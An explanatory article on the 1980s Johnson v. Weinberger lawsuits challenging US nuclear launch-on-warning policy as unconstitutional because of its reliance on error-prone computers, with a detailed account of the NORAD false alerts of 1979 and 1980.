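# Johnson v. Weinberger: the lawsuits against launch on warning and its reliance on computers

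## What is launch on warning, and why did it depend on computers?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before anyone has confirmed that an enemy warhead has exploded. In two lawsuits from the 1980s, both called *Johnson v. Weinberger*, Clifford Johnson, a computer professional at Stanford, asked US federal courts to declare the practice unconstitutional. The defendant, Caspar Weinberger, was Secretary of Defense. Johnson argued that launch on warning left so little time for human decision that error-prone computers would in effect start the war. No court decided in any reported ruling whether he was right.

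Launch on warning is an answer to a weakness of missiles in silos. In the early 1980s the United States spread its long-range nuclear weapons over bombers, submarines and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Most of the ICBMs were Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos. A submarine on patrol is hard to find, and a bomber can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, but a silo cannot move and nobody can recall a launched missile. The silos' immobility mattered little while Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to hit such small, hardened targets, but their accuracy was improving. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable, the radius of the circle inside which half the warheads fall. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) gives about 1,400 metres for an older Soviet missile and 350 metres for a newer one.

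The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Ronald Reagan had asked to study the future of the ICBMs, concluded in April 1983 that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its own missile force. Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a survey for Congress, explained why some people doubted that such an attack would work. Neither side had ever flown an ICBM over the North Pole, the blast and dust from the first warheads would disable or deflect those close behind, and thousands of warheads would have to arrive on a precise schedule that no one could rehearse in full. The usual reply was that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could do, even if they were wrong.

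If the silos were vulnerable, a President who saw an attack coming could either ride it out and retaliate with whatever survived, or launch the missiles before the incoming warheads reached their silos. Launching on a false alert would start a nuclear war by accident, but waiting during a real attack would mean losing most of the country's ICBMs. Fear of the first error had led the United States to prefer missiles that could survive an attack before launch, as Medalia explains, but the new Soviet accuracy made that preference harder to maintain.

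The President's time to decide would have depended on where the attack came from. A Soviet ICBM would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine would take less than half that, according to *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981). Medalia cites Pentagon testimony that such a flight could last as little as 7 minutes. Soviet submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to threaten silos, but they could hit bomber bases, radars, command posts and Washington.

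Detecting an attack and launching missiles in response would take up much of the half hour. Warning satellites could spot a launch within seconds, though the processed data took minutes to arrive. The northern radars would pick up the missiles within about 15 minutes, roughly halfway through their flight. The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that obtains and publishes secret records, has released a 1975 report from the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. The report estimated that Minuteman missiles would need about seven minutes to reach high altitude once the President had decided to launch. A President who waited for the northern radars would therefore have about eight minutes to hear the evidence, consult and choose. A submarine strike on Washington could land before those radars detected any ICBMs.

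### The warning chain

The first report of an attack would come from three satellites, each fixed over one point on the Earth and watching for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. Computers had to process the raw signals before anyone could read them, and the system compared each glow with the recorded signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other events on the ground and in the atmosphere can look much the same. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which came out of a Senate inquiry, describes the sensitivity of the satellites as a continuing problem. Operators needed them sensitive enough to miss no launch, so the satellites also produced a steady flow of detections that turned out to be harmless.

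Ground radars provided a second source of warning. Stations in Greenland, Alaska and England covered the ICBM routes. Newer radars in Massachusetts and California watched for submarine-launched missiles, older ones in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico, and another in North Dakota would detect ICBMs near the end of their flight. Computers beside the sensors did the first processing here too. Radars track solid objects while satellites detect heat, so a single natural event was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. The Pentagon therefore required data from two different warning systems to detect and confirm an attack, a rule that planners called dual phenomenology.

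Most of the radars reported only to NORAD, the US-Canadian command whose centre lay inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data, and a separate communications computer formatted the results as messages and sent them to three other command posts: the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the land-based missiles and nuclear bombers, near Omaha; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the newer coastal radars also sent data directly to all four posts. For a submarine attack, an officer at SAC could therefore compare two separate computations, one using data straight from the sensors and one sent through NORAD. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts. This design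 contributed to the false alerts of June 1980.

None of this equipment was new. Hart and Goldwater note that planners conceived NORAD's system in 1968, but it did not enter service until 1979. Borning writes that its main Honeywell computers came from a series designed in the mid-1960s mainly for batch processing, in which a computer works through queued jobs instead of responding to live events.

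People first became involved when the data reached the displays. If the data looked threatening or merely odd, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference, the lowest level of formal call. They held several a day in 1979, nearly all routine, and each ended when the NORAD commander judged whether a threat existed. If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could direct early measures to protect the forces. Officers convened four of these between October 1979 and June 1980. The next level was the missile attack conference, which would bring in the President and all other senior officials. According to Borning, nobody had called one as of 1987.

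SAC's commander could act before the President did only to save aircraft, by sending bomber crews to their planes to start engines and wait. Only the President could order the use of nuclear weapons. His order would go out as an emergency action message, a coded text in a rigid format, and Hamre and colleagues point out that the forces stood ready to execute any message that met the specifications. A correct code showed that the order came from someone with the authority to give it, but not that the warning behind it was accurate.

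Computers processed the signals, combined and analysed them, wrote the messages and drove the displays. Human analysts could not have done that work in the time available. Hart and Goldwater accepted this, but insisted that the country was not "controlled" by its machines, because trained people weighed the data at every step and only they could order a response. Harold Brown, Weinberger's predecessor, made a similar argument in a secret 1980 memo to President Carter that Time later reported. Brown wrote that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading indications, but that there was no chance anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. Both assurances came after false alerts in which nobody had been close to launching missiles. It is less clear whether they would hold for a launch on warning, when people would have only a few minutes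 to doubt what the screen showed, and Johnson took that question to court.

### What the terms meant, and what officials would say

The terms were ambiguous, partly deliberately. *Terminology*, by the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, distinguishes between launching before the enemy has fired anything, while enemy missiles are in flight, and after the first warhead has exploded. Launch on warning usually means the second. The third includes riding out the whole attack before responding, but also launching as soon as one explosion is confirmed, which some writers call launch on impact.

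American officials preferred the phrase "launch under attack", and sources disagree about whether it differed from launch on warning. Medalia calls it a variant that some people defined as waiting for high confidence that a massive attack was under way, and others as waiting until warheads had exploded on US soil. But a Joint Chiefs of Staff dictionary from the late 1970s defined it as carrying out the nuclear war plan after "tactical warning" of an attack and "prior to first impact", which is what others meant by launch on warning. According to the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, military spokesmen sometimes denied a policy of launch on warning while admitting to launch under attack. Under the Joint Chiefs' definition that denial meant very little, though the policies would have differed if commanders really required better evidence before firing.

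Launch on warning left so little time that officials had to settle most questions beforehand. Medalia lists some of them: how much of the force to fire for a given size of attack, at which targets, and whether the missiles should leave armed or wait for a signal in flight. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed firing only about 50 Minuteman missiles, unarmed, and arming them in flight with a coded command. The procedure would be fixed in advance, so national leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was in progress. Garwin thought this plan was no more prone to accidental launch than existing arrangements. Borning objected that Garwin's figures covered the chance of a stray signal being mistaken for a launch code but ignored the many other things that could go wrong. The plan relied on satellites alone, without a radar check, and Soviet commanders who saw 50 missiles coming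 could not know they were unarmed.

Supporters had a serious case for launch on warning. It needed no new missiles, only several billion dollars' worth of better sensors and communications, and an enemy who expected to hit empty silos had less reason to attack them. Opponents answered that the policy made it too easy to start a nuclear war, and that Soviet leaders, knowing a false alert in Colorado could lead the United States to destroy most of their ICBMs, would feel compelled to adopt the same policy.

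According to Medalia, the government's official position in 1981 was to neither confirm nor deny that the United States would launch on warning. The policy had a purpose, since an enemy that could not rule out a launch on warning had to plan for one. General Ellis of SAC made this point to Congress, in testimony that Borning quotes, calling launch on warning "an option we have and must maintain". The Pentagon's December 1980 review of missile basing described it as "available now" but also warned that a country relying on it would invite the Soviets to blind its sensors first. In May 1981 the Senate voted $31.2 million for a new sensor system whose backers said it would improve the ability to launch on warning.

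Officials hinted more openly at launch on warning after the Reagan administration decided to put its new MX missile into existing silos, which its commission had just described as vulnerable. Weinberger and General John Vessey, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the plan before a Senate committee in May 1983. They said repeatedly that the missiles would be at risk "only if we ride out the attack", and Vessey remarked that the Soviets had no assurance the United States would do so. When senators asked whether this meant a move towards launch under attack, both men declined to answer. War plans had contained such an option since October 1979, but they were still secret in 1984. A citizen could learn from the public record only that officials said the country could launch on warning and would not say whether it would.

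### How a federal lawsuit proceeds

A plaintiff starts a federal lawsuit by filing a complaint in a district court, the trial court. The complaint sets out the facts, the law the defendant allegedly broke, and the remedy the plaintiff wants, which may be a declaratory judgment, a ruling that states what the law is without ordering anyone to act. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the start. The judge then assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether a court could do anything about them. If not, the case ends without a trial or any testing of the evidence. The plaintiff can appeal to a court of appeals, which for California is the Ninth Circuit, and the judges there may uphold the dismissal for a different reason from the trial judge's. The losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it seldom does. Two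 grounds for dismissal matter most here. The first is lack of standing, the right to sue, which requires a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The second is that the case raises a political question, an issue that courts decline to decide because it belongs to Congress or the President, or because there is no workable legal standard for settling it.

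## Who brought the case, and what did the complaints say?

Clifford Johnson filed the first *Johnson v. Weinberger* complaint on 29 February 1984, acting as his own lawyer. In August 1985, he posted a message headed "Can a computer declare war?" to Stanford's electronic bulletin boards. In it, writing about himself in the third person, he described the plaintiff as a Londoner and computer professional who was moved to act by the deployment of cruise missiles in his home town. A week later, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), an email digest about computer failures, printed the message's introduction and the first part of the complaint in its second issue, but omitted the much longer appeal hearing transcript that followed.

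The first of these low-flying American nuclear missiles reached Britain in November 1983, three months before Johnson sued. They went to Greenham Common, an air base about 50 miles west of London, so "home town" was a loose description. The silos that made launch on warning attractive were in the United States, but Britain, as an ally with American missiles on its soil, would have been unlikely to escape a nuclear war that began with a false alert in Colorado. Johnson later included injury to allies in his definition of the policy.

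### The computer professionals who backed him

Johnson wrote that he sued with the "advice and endorsement" of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) trace the group to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox PARC, a corporate research laboratory. Severo Ornstein, a founder, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. Stanford researchers and graduate students soon joined the discussions. The members chose a name in the summer of 1982 and registered the group as a non-profit in early 1983, about a year before Johnson went to court.

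CPSR's members were already worried about the danger Johnson would describe in his complaint. An early CPSR advertisement for the San Jose Mercury News warned that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war". Members were less sure how to argue the point. Lucy Suchman, who helped run the Palo Alto chapter, often led discussions about whether to object that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the technical argument. In 1984 Suchman, Smith and Ornstein criticised a Pentagon programme of artificial intelligence research. They argued that any computer system may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations, and that nobody should use one to make decisions with potentially devastating consequences. Johnson applied much the same reasoning to missile warning and drew a constitutional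 conclusion from it.

Activists had connected launch on warning with computers before Johnson did. *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981), an article in the magazine Science for the People, had the subtitle "The Pentagon's Computer Game". CPSR members in Madison, Wisconsin, prepared a paper on computer unreliability and nuclear war for a workshop in October 1983, four months before Johnson filed.

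CPSR was not a plaintiff. According to Finn and DuPont, its non-profit status required it to work mainly through education and barred it from lobbying for specific legislation, so advising a private citizen's lawsuit may have suited it better than campaigning for a bill. Its records at Stanford include folders titled "Doomsday lawsuit" and "Constitution v. arms race". Both may concern Johnson, but Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* (2019) lists only the titles. CPSR dissolved in 2013. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman winner CPSRs Norbert Wiener award* lists the possibility of launch on warning among the group's original concerns.

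Other computer professionals drew different conclusions from the same facts. Martin Moore, whose letter appeared in the same issue of Neumann's digest as Johnson's message, had written most of the central software for a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys stray rockets. He pointed out that nobody could fully test that system, or the country's missile warning software, under real conditions, but he still thought the risk of failure in his own system was acceptably low. He expected that somebody would eventually give a computer system life-and-death authority over the planet, perhaps for launch on warning, and he wanted good engineers to stay and make it reliable.

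As Moore's letter shows, Johnson had to establish that errors in the warning software made an accidental war likely enough to matter legally. Showing that the software might contain errors was not enough, since all large programs do. But a risk that is tolerable at a rocket range may be intolerable in a system that can start a nuclear war, and Moore himself sympathised with people who thought any risk too great in missile defence.

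### The 1984 complaint

Johnson's complaint had two counts, or separate legal claims. The first consisted of seven short paragraphs and a one-sentence request. Paragraph 1 set out the parts of the Constitution he relied on: Article I, which gives Congress the power to declare war, and Article II, which makes the President Commander in Chief.

In paragraph 2, Johnson defined "launch-on-warning capability" as any set of procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in retaliation after an "electronically generated warning" of attack, but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that "actual hostilities" had begun with the country presumed responsible. The definition covered procedures that merely allowed such a launch, so it included the option that officials admitted to having.

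Other words narrowed the claim. Johnson referred to "non-recoverable" missiles, which left out bombers, since their crews could turn back. The launch also had to be "retaliatory". By the time of his appeal Johnson had a lawyer, Claudia Brisson, who explained some of these limits to three judges in July 1985. She was asked about missiles built to intercept other missiles. According to the transcript, the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), she replied that the complaint covered cruise missiles and long-range strategic missiles aimed at an enemy country, but not interceptors. President Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", was therefore outside the case. CPSR spent much of the 1980s opposing that programme, so on this point Johnson's suit was much narrower than his supporters' campaign.

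The claim was also limited to peacetime. Brisson told the judges that "actual hostilities" meant fighting of any kind, with guns or nuclear warheads, and that the complaint would no longer apply once a war had begun. Johnson did not ask the court to rule on whether the United States could ever use nuclear weapons, or whether a President could retaliate after a confirmed attack.

Paragraph 3 of the complaint addressed whether there was a dispute to sue over. Johnson alleged that the government presumed launch on warning to be constitutional in peacetime, and that its use by Weinberger or his successors was "openly threatened and certainly possible". He did not allege outright that the military had orders to launch on warning.

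Johnson made his central argument in the next three paragraphs. In paragraph 4 he alleged that the time available was too short for "competent judgment by the President or by his agents". He chose the word "competent" carefully. If the Pentagon showed that officers watched the screens and that only the President could order a launch, Johnson could accept both facts and still argue that people with a few minutes to act had no real means of checking the computers' output.

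He concluded from this in paragraph 5 that launch on warning was "essentially autonomous" and created a "substantial probability" of accidental nuclear war through "computer-related error". He gave no figure for the probability. He attached Hart and Goldwater's Senate report on the false alerts as evidence. The phrase "computer-related" could cover an operator's mistake at a terminal, a failed component or a fault in a program.

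In paragraph 6, Johnson argued that the probability of accidental war substantially surrendered both Congress's power to declare war and the President's ability to command the armed forces. Launch on warning was therefore "doubly repugnant to the Constitution". On this theory the violation had already happened, because the government gave up the two powers when it accepted a substantial chance that a machine's error would start a war. A court did not need to wait for a launch, when it would be too late to act. But the theory made the case depend on a probability that no one had measured.

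When a judge asked whether Congress could cure Johnson's objections, Brisson agreed that its approval would settle the claim about declaring war. The claim about the President would remain, because a statute authorising launch on warning would still leave him no time to exercise his own discretion. Johnson argued that the President could not constitutionally delegate that discretion to a computer. If a court had accepted this second claim, Congress and the President together could not have adopted launch on warning in peacetime.

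In paragraph 7, Johnson stated his personal stake in the case, saying that the threat of launch on warning gravely jeopardised his life and property. The same was true of almost everyone else, and Brisson told the judges that the threat of injury was "not only to the plaintiff but to all of us". This was persuasive rhetoric but a legally risky argument, and the Ninth Circuit disposed of the second suit for lack of standing in 1988.

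The second count alleged that launch on warning violated Article 2(3) of the United Nations Charter, a treaty that binds the United States. The article requires members to settle their disputes peacefully, without endangering international peace, security or justice. This count did not depend on how the Constitution divides power between Congress and the President, so in theory it could have survived even if Johnson lost his arguments about both.

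### Why he asked only for a declaration

Johnson asked the court to declare peacetime launch-on-warning capability unconstitutional. He did not ask for money or for an injunction, a court order forbidding the Pentagon to do something. One of the judges at the 1985 hearing questioned what the declaration was meant to achieve, and asked whether Johnson wanted the court to stop the executive branch from carrying out the policy.

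Brisson's answer was mainly about evidence. To get an injunction, Johnson would have had to prove what orders the missile crews were under. That would have required military personnel to testify about secret procedures, which the government would certainly have resisted. She argued that a declaration required only "public knowledge of what procedures are reported to be in existence". The court could assume that the reports were true and decide whether such procedures would be lawful.

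This approach suited the stage of the case because Weinberger had moved to dismiss without answering the complaint. Brisson could therefore remind the judges that they had to accept Johnson's factual allegations and that the government had denied none of them. A declaration also would not have required judges to supervise nuclear war plans.

Brisson presented the declaration as a possible first step. The transcript is garbled here, but she seems to have meant that service members who took a court's ruling seriously might then come forward to testify, and that their evidence could support a later request for an injunction. She also expected the executive to renounce the policy if a court declared it unlawful. The declaration would not order anyone to act, so Johnson was relying on officials and officers to follow it voluntarily.

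The drawback of relying on public knowledge became clear when a judge asked whether launch-on-warning capability already existed or the government was only developing it. Brisson first answered that Johnson did allege it existed, then fell back on the complaint's wording, that it was openly threatened and certainly possible. The judge called this "conclusionary", meaning that it asserted a conclusion without the facts to support it. Brisson eventually told the court that the capability existed, since the equipment was there and the rest was a matter of orders, but that the complaint might need an amendment. Given what the secret war plans contained, Johnson was closer to the truth than he could show, but because the plans were secret, his allegations looked speculative.

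### The second complaint

Thomas Robertson and William Brockett of Keker & Brockett, a San Francisco law firm, represented Johnson on appeal in the second suit. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (Beezer, 1988), quoted the new definition and summarised the claims.

Judge Beezer did not say when Johnson filed the suit. He wrote that the trial court dismissed it on 29 April 1987 and refused to alter that judgment on 17 June 1986, so one of the years must be wrong. Either way, Johnson had filed by April 1987.

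The new complaint was about "Launch on Warning" itself, where the old one had been about a "capability". Its definition differed in several ways:

| Part of the definition | 1984 complaint | Second complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | "any set of procedures" | "a set of procedures" |
| Warning | "electronically generated warning of attacking missiles" | "valid tactical (in-flight) warning of attacking Soviet missiles" |
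| Attacker | Any state presumed responsible | The Soviet Union |
| Launch comes before | Conclusive confirmation that "actual hostilities" have begun | "Unequivocal confirmation" that a Soviet missile has exploded, directly injuring the United States or its allies |

The new description of the warning was closer to the military's language. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already under way, as opposed to intelligence that an enemy is preparing one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had used the term in their definition of launch under attack. Under Johnson's earlier wording, an official could have objected that the United States would never fire on a mere electronic signal. That objection was harder to make against a definition so close to the Joint Chiefs', which is a likely reason for the change, though Beezer gave none.

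Johnson must have used "valid" to describe a warning that had passed the military's checks. If he had meant "true", his definition would have left out the false warnings his case was about. He also went on to allege that launch on warning relied on "error-prone" computers and made a launch more likely before any person had positively identified an attack. In the second complaint, he therefore took account of the government's best factual point, that nobody would act on raw data from one sensor, and answered that a warning could pass every check and still be wrong.

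The new cut-off point widened the claim in one respect. The 1984 definition excluded any launch made after fighting with the presumed attacker had begun. The later definition had no such limit, so it would have covered a launch during a conventional war in Europe as long as no Soviet missile had exploded. Such a war was a realistic path to a nuclear crisis, but the argument about Congress's power to declare war would have been weaker during one, especially if Congress had already declared it.

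Johnson kept both of his claims about the division of powers. He alleged that launch on warning "usurps Congress' power to declare war" and that it took over the President's power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The second claim was narrower than in 1984, when he had written of the President's ability to command the armed forces. The new wording focused on the one decision that the government itself said belonged to the President alone.

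The main addition was a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to take private property for public use without just compensation. In Beezer's summary, Johnson combined the two protections by claiming that launch on warning threatened his life and property without just compensation and so denied him due process. The 1984 complaint had described the same danger, but it had based its constitutional claims on the powers of Congress and the President, not on any right of Johnson's own. Because the Fifth Amendment protects individuals, the new claim let him assert such a right, but it did not make the threatened harm more certain or more particular to him.

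Johnson's claim under the United Nations Charter was a full count in 1984, but by the second appeal he made it only in a footnote, where he asserted that launch on warning jeopardised world peace. In the same footnote he alleged a violation of the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. His lawyers did not develop either point in their brief, and the judges declined to consider them.

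Johnson sued again in 1989, this time naming the missile chain of command. A catalogue entry from Investigative Reporters and Editors, a journalists' organisation, describes a San Francisco Bay Guardian story of 17 May that year about a Stanford "computer whiz" suing the federal government for the third time because he believed a computer could accidentally start a nuclear war.

| Suit | Filed | Defendants | Claims |
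|---|---|---|---|
| First *Johnson v. Weinberger* | 29 February 1984 | Secretary of Defense Weinberger | Surrender of Congress's power to declare war and the President's power of command; breach of the UN Charter |
| Second *Johnson v. Weinberger* | By April 1987 | Secretary of Defense Weinberger | Loss of Congress's and the President's war powers; Fifth Amendment; environmental law and UN Charter in a footnote on appeal |
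| Third suit | By May 1989 | Missile chain of command | Danger that a computer could start a nuclear war by accident |

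## Which false alerts did Johnson rely on, and what do they show?

Johnson's main evidence that computers could start a war by mistake was the 16-page Senate report he attached to the 1984 complaint. John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had asked for it in June 1980, two weeks after NORAD's equipment had twice sent out false reports of a Soviet attack. He gave the job to two committee members, Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a conservative Arizona Republican. Hart went to Cheyenne Mountain and the Pentagon for briefings, and committee staff visited SAC. The senators finished the report in October 1980.

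Hart and Goldwater concentrated on the alerts of 3 and 6 June 1980 and mentioned the alarm of 9 November 1979 only as an entry in a list. Much of what is now known about all three comes from memos that were still secret when Johnson sued. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects many of them. This fuller record is in some ways more favourable to Johnson than the one he could use.

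### What the conference counts mean

According to the report, duty officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, about 6.8 a day. Johnson's lawyer, Brisson, read the figure to the appeal judges in 1985 and, according to the Ninth Circuit transcript, introduced it as evidence of "thousands of false alerts" each year.

That was a misreading. Hart and Goldwater used "routine" for conferences about events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches. All 3,703 began either because a sensor had detected something physical or because operators had repositioned or reconfigured a sensor and might get odd readings from it. Few people on those calls can have thought an attack was under way. The senators counted conferences about possible threats to North America separately, and those were much rarer.

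| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about 4 a day in 1979 to about 12 a day in the first half of 1980, and the senators did not explain why.

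The figure of 3,703 does not include computer faults. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Johnson's complaint was about "computer-related error", and his best source contained only a rough estimate of how often that happened.

Computers or their test data caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, and real objects set off the other two. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence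 in the system" with four or five minutes left. He wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought in the Secretary of Defense. The officer considered it but rightly departed from procedure and held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four real missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training, and NORAD worked out where each might land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that day that the possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

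The 18-month period the senators covered also excludes at least one earlier computer alarm that reached the same level. According to Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, a threat assessment conference in June 1978 lasted seven minutes before NORAD found a computer mistake in the North Dakota radar system.

### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, of 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The warning came from a test scenario that had somehow got into the live display. NORAD's system automatically passed it on, as designed, to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. Programmers had written the scenario to look like a mass raid, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false.

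In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Brown explained to President Carter how officers caught the error. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had seen no launches, though both were working normally. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute, because they received some sensor data directly. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false in under six minutes by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the first appearance of the test data.

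Ten fighters had taken off by then. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a President would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the President or the Secretary of Defense on board.

Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their planes. Brown's account is more credible because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the commands' own reports, but he was also defending his department.

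Nobody fully explained the cause. Borning, like many others, wrote that a test tape had reached the operational system through human error. Investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), then told the Air Force chief of staff that they could not, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. It opened a separate test facility in September 1980.

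The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters". American officials drafted a stiff reply. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote privately that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

The alerts that Hart and Goldwater investigated had a different cause. In late May 1980, the equipment that prepared NORAD's constant filler messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros in the missile counts with 2s. Brown described the results to Carter on 7 June, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The results included a six-second episode on 28 May that stayed secret for decades.

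| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles | None | 9,000 missiles |
| 3 June | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 ICBMs | 200 submarine missiles; later, apparently, 220 ICBMs | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 ICBMs | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

NORAD's own warning screen showed none of these missiles because it received its data by another route. As a result, the people responsible for judging the warning could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

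At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, as his instructions required on any indication of attack. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

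Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the northern radars. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Soon afterward, a display showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

Air Force personnel later told the Senate inquiry that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Yet the Pentagon officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference about 24 minutes into the incident, according to the chronology in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). Hart and Goldwater explained this as a way of ending the incident and making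 sure everyone knew there was no threat. That explanation is odd, because a conference at that level triggers protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes after the conference began, although NORAD had already assessed the warning as false, and stayed up for several hours. Near Washington, the President's emergency command plane had taxied into position for take-off before an officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

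The best-known story about these alerts may be from the same night. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say the other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the 2s in the missile count both fit June better.

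NORAD had no recording that pointed to the source of the fault, so its engineers left the computers in the same configuration, installed software to catch a repeat, and waited. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the software did not catch it in time. SAC mistakenly sent its crews to start their engines, as it had three days earlier. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood its crews down after 17 minutes. The incident did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

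NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The original system returned to normal operation in November 1980, five months after the alerts. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip on a circuit board that connected the message equipment to the outgoing line. The Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, brought a duplicate of the board to a hearing in May 1981, published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981). He stressed that the sensors and the main computer had worked without error.

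The chip is probably the right explanation, but that explanation has gaps. In July 1980 Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected chip fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A fault that changes zeros into 2s also cannot produce a display of 9,000 missiles, or of 6.

The chip also mattered less than the design around it. Engineers had long had ways to protect messages against a bad component. The sender attaches a check value calculated from the message's contents, the receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals an error. Borning called it "a grave oversight" that NORAD reported nuclear attacks without any such check. Afterwards, NORAD added one, gave its staff a display of what they were sending to the other posts, and removed the missile counts from the test message. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's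 data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their planes.

### Two readings of the record

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the false information and prevented any irrevocable step. Much in the record supports them. No alarm reached a missile attack conference, the bombers stayed on the ground, and on each occasion officers doubted the displays within minutes. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, still cites the report as evidence that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated".

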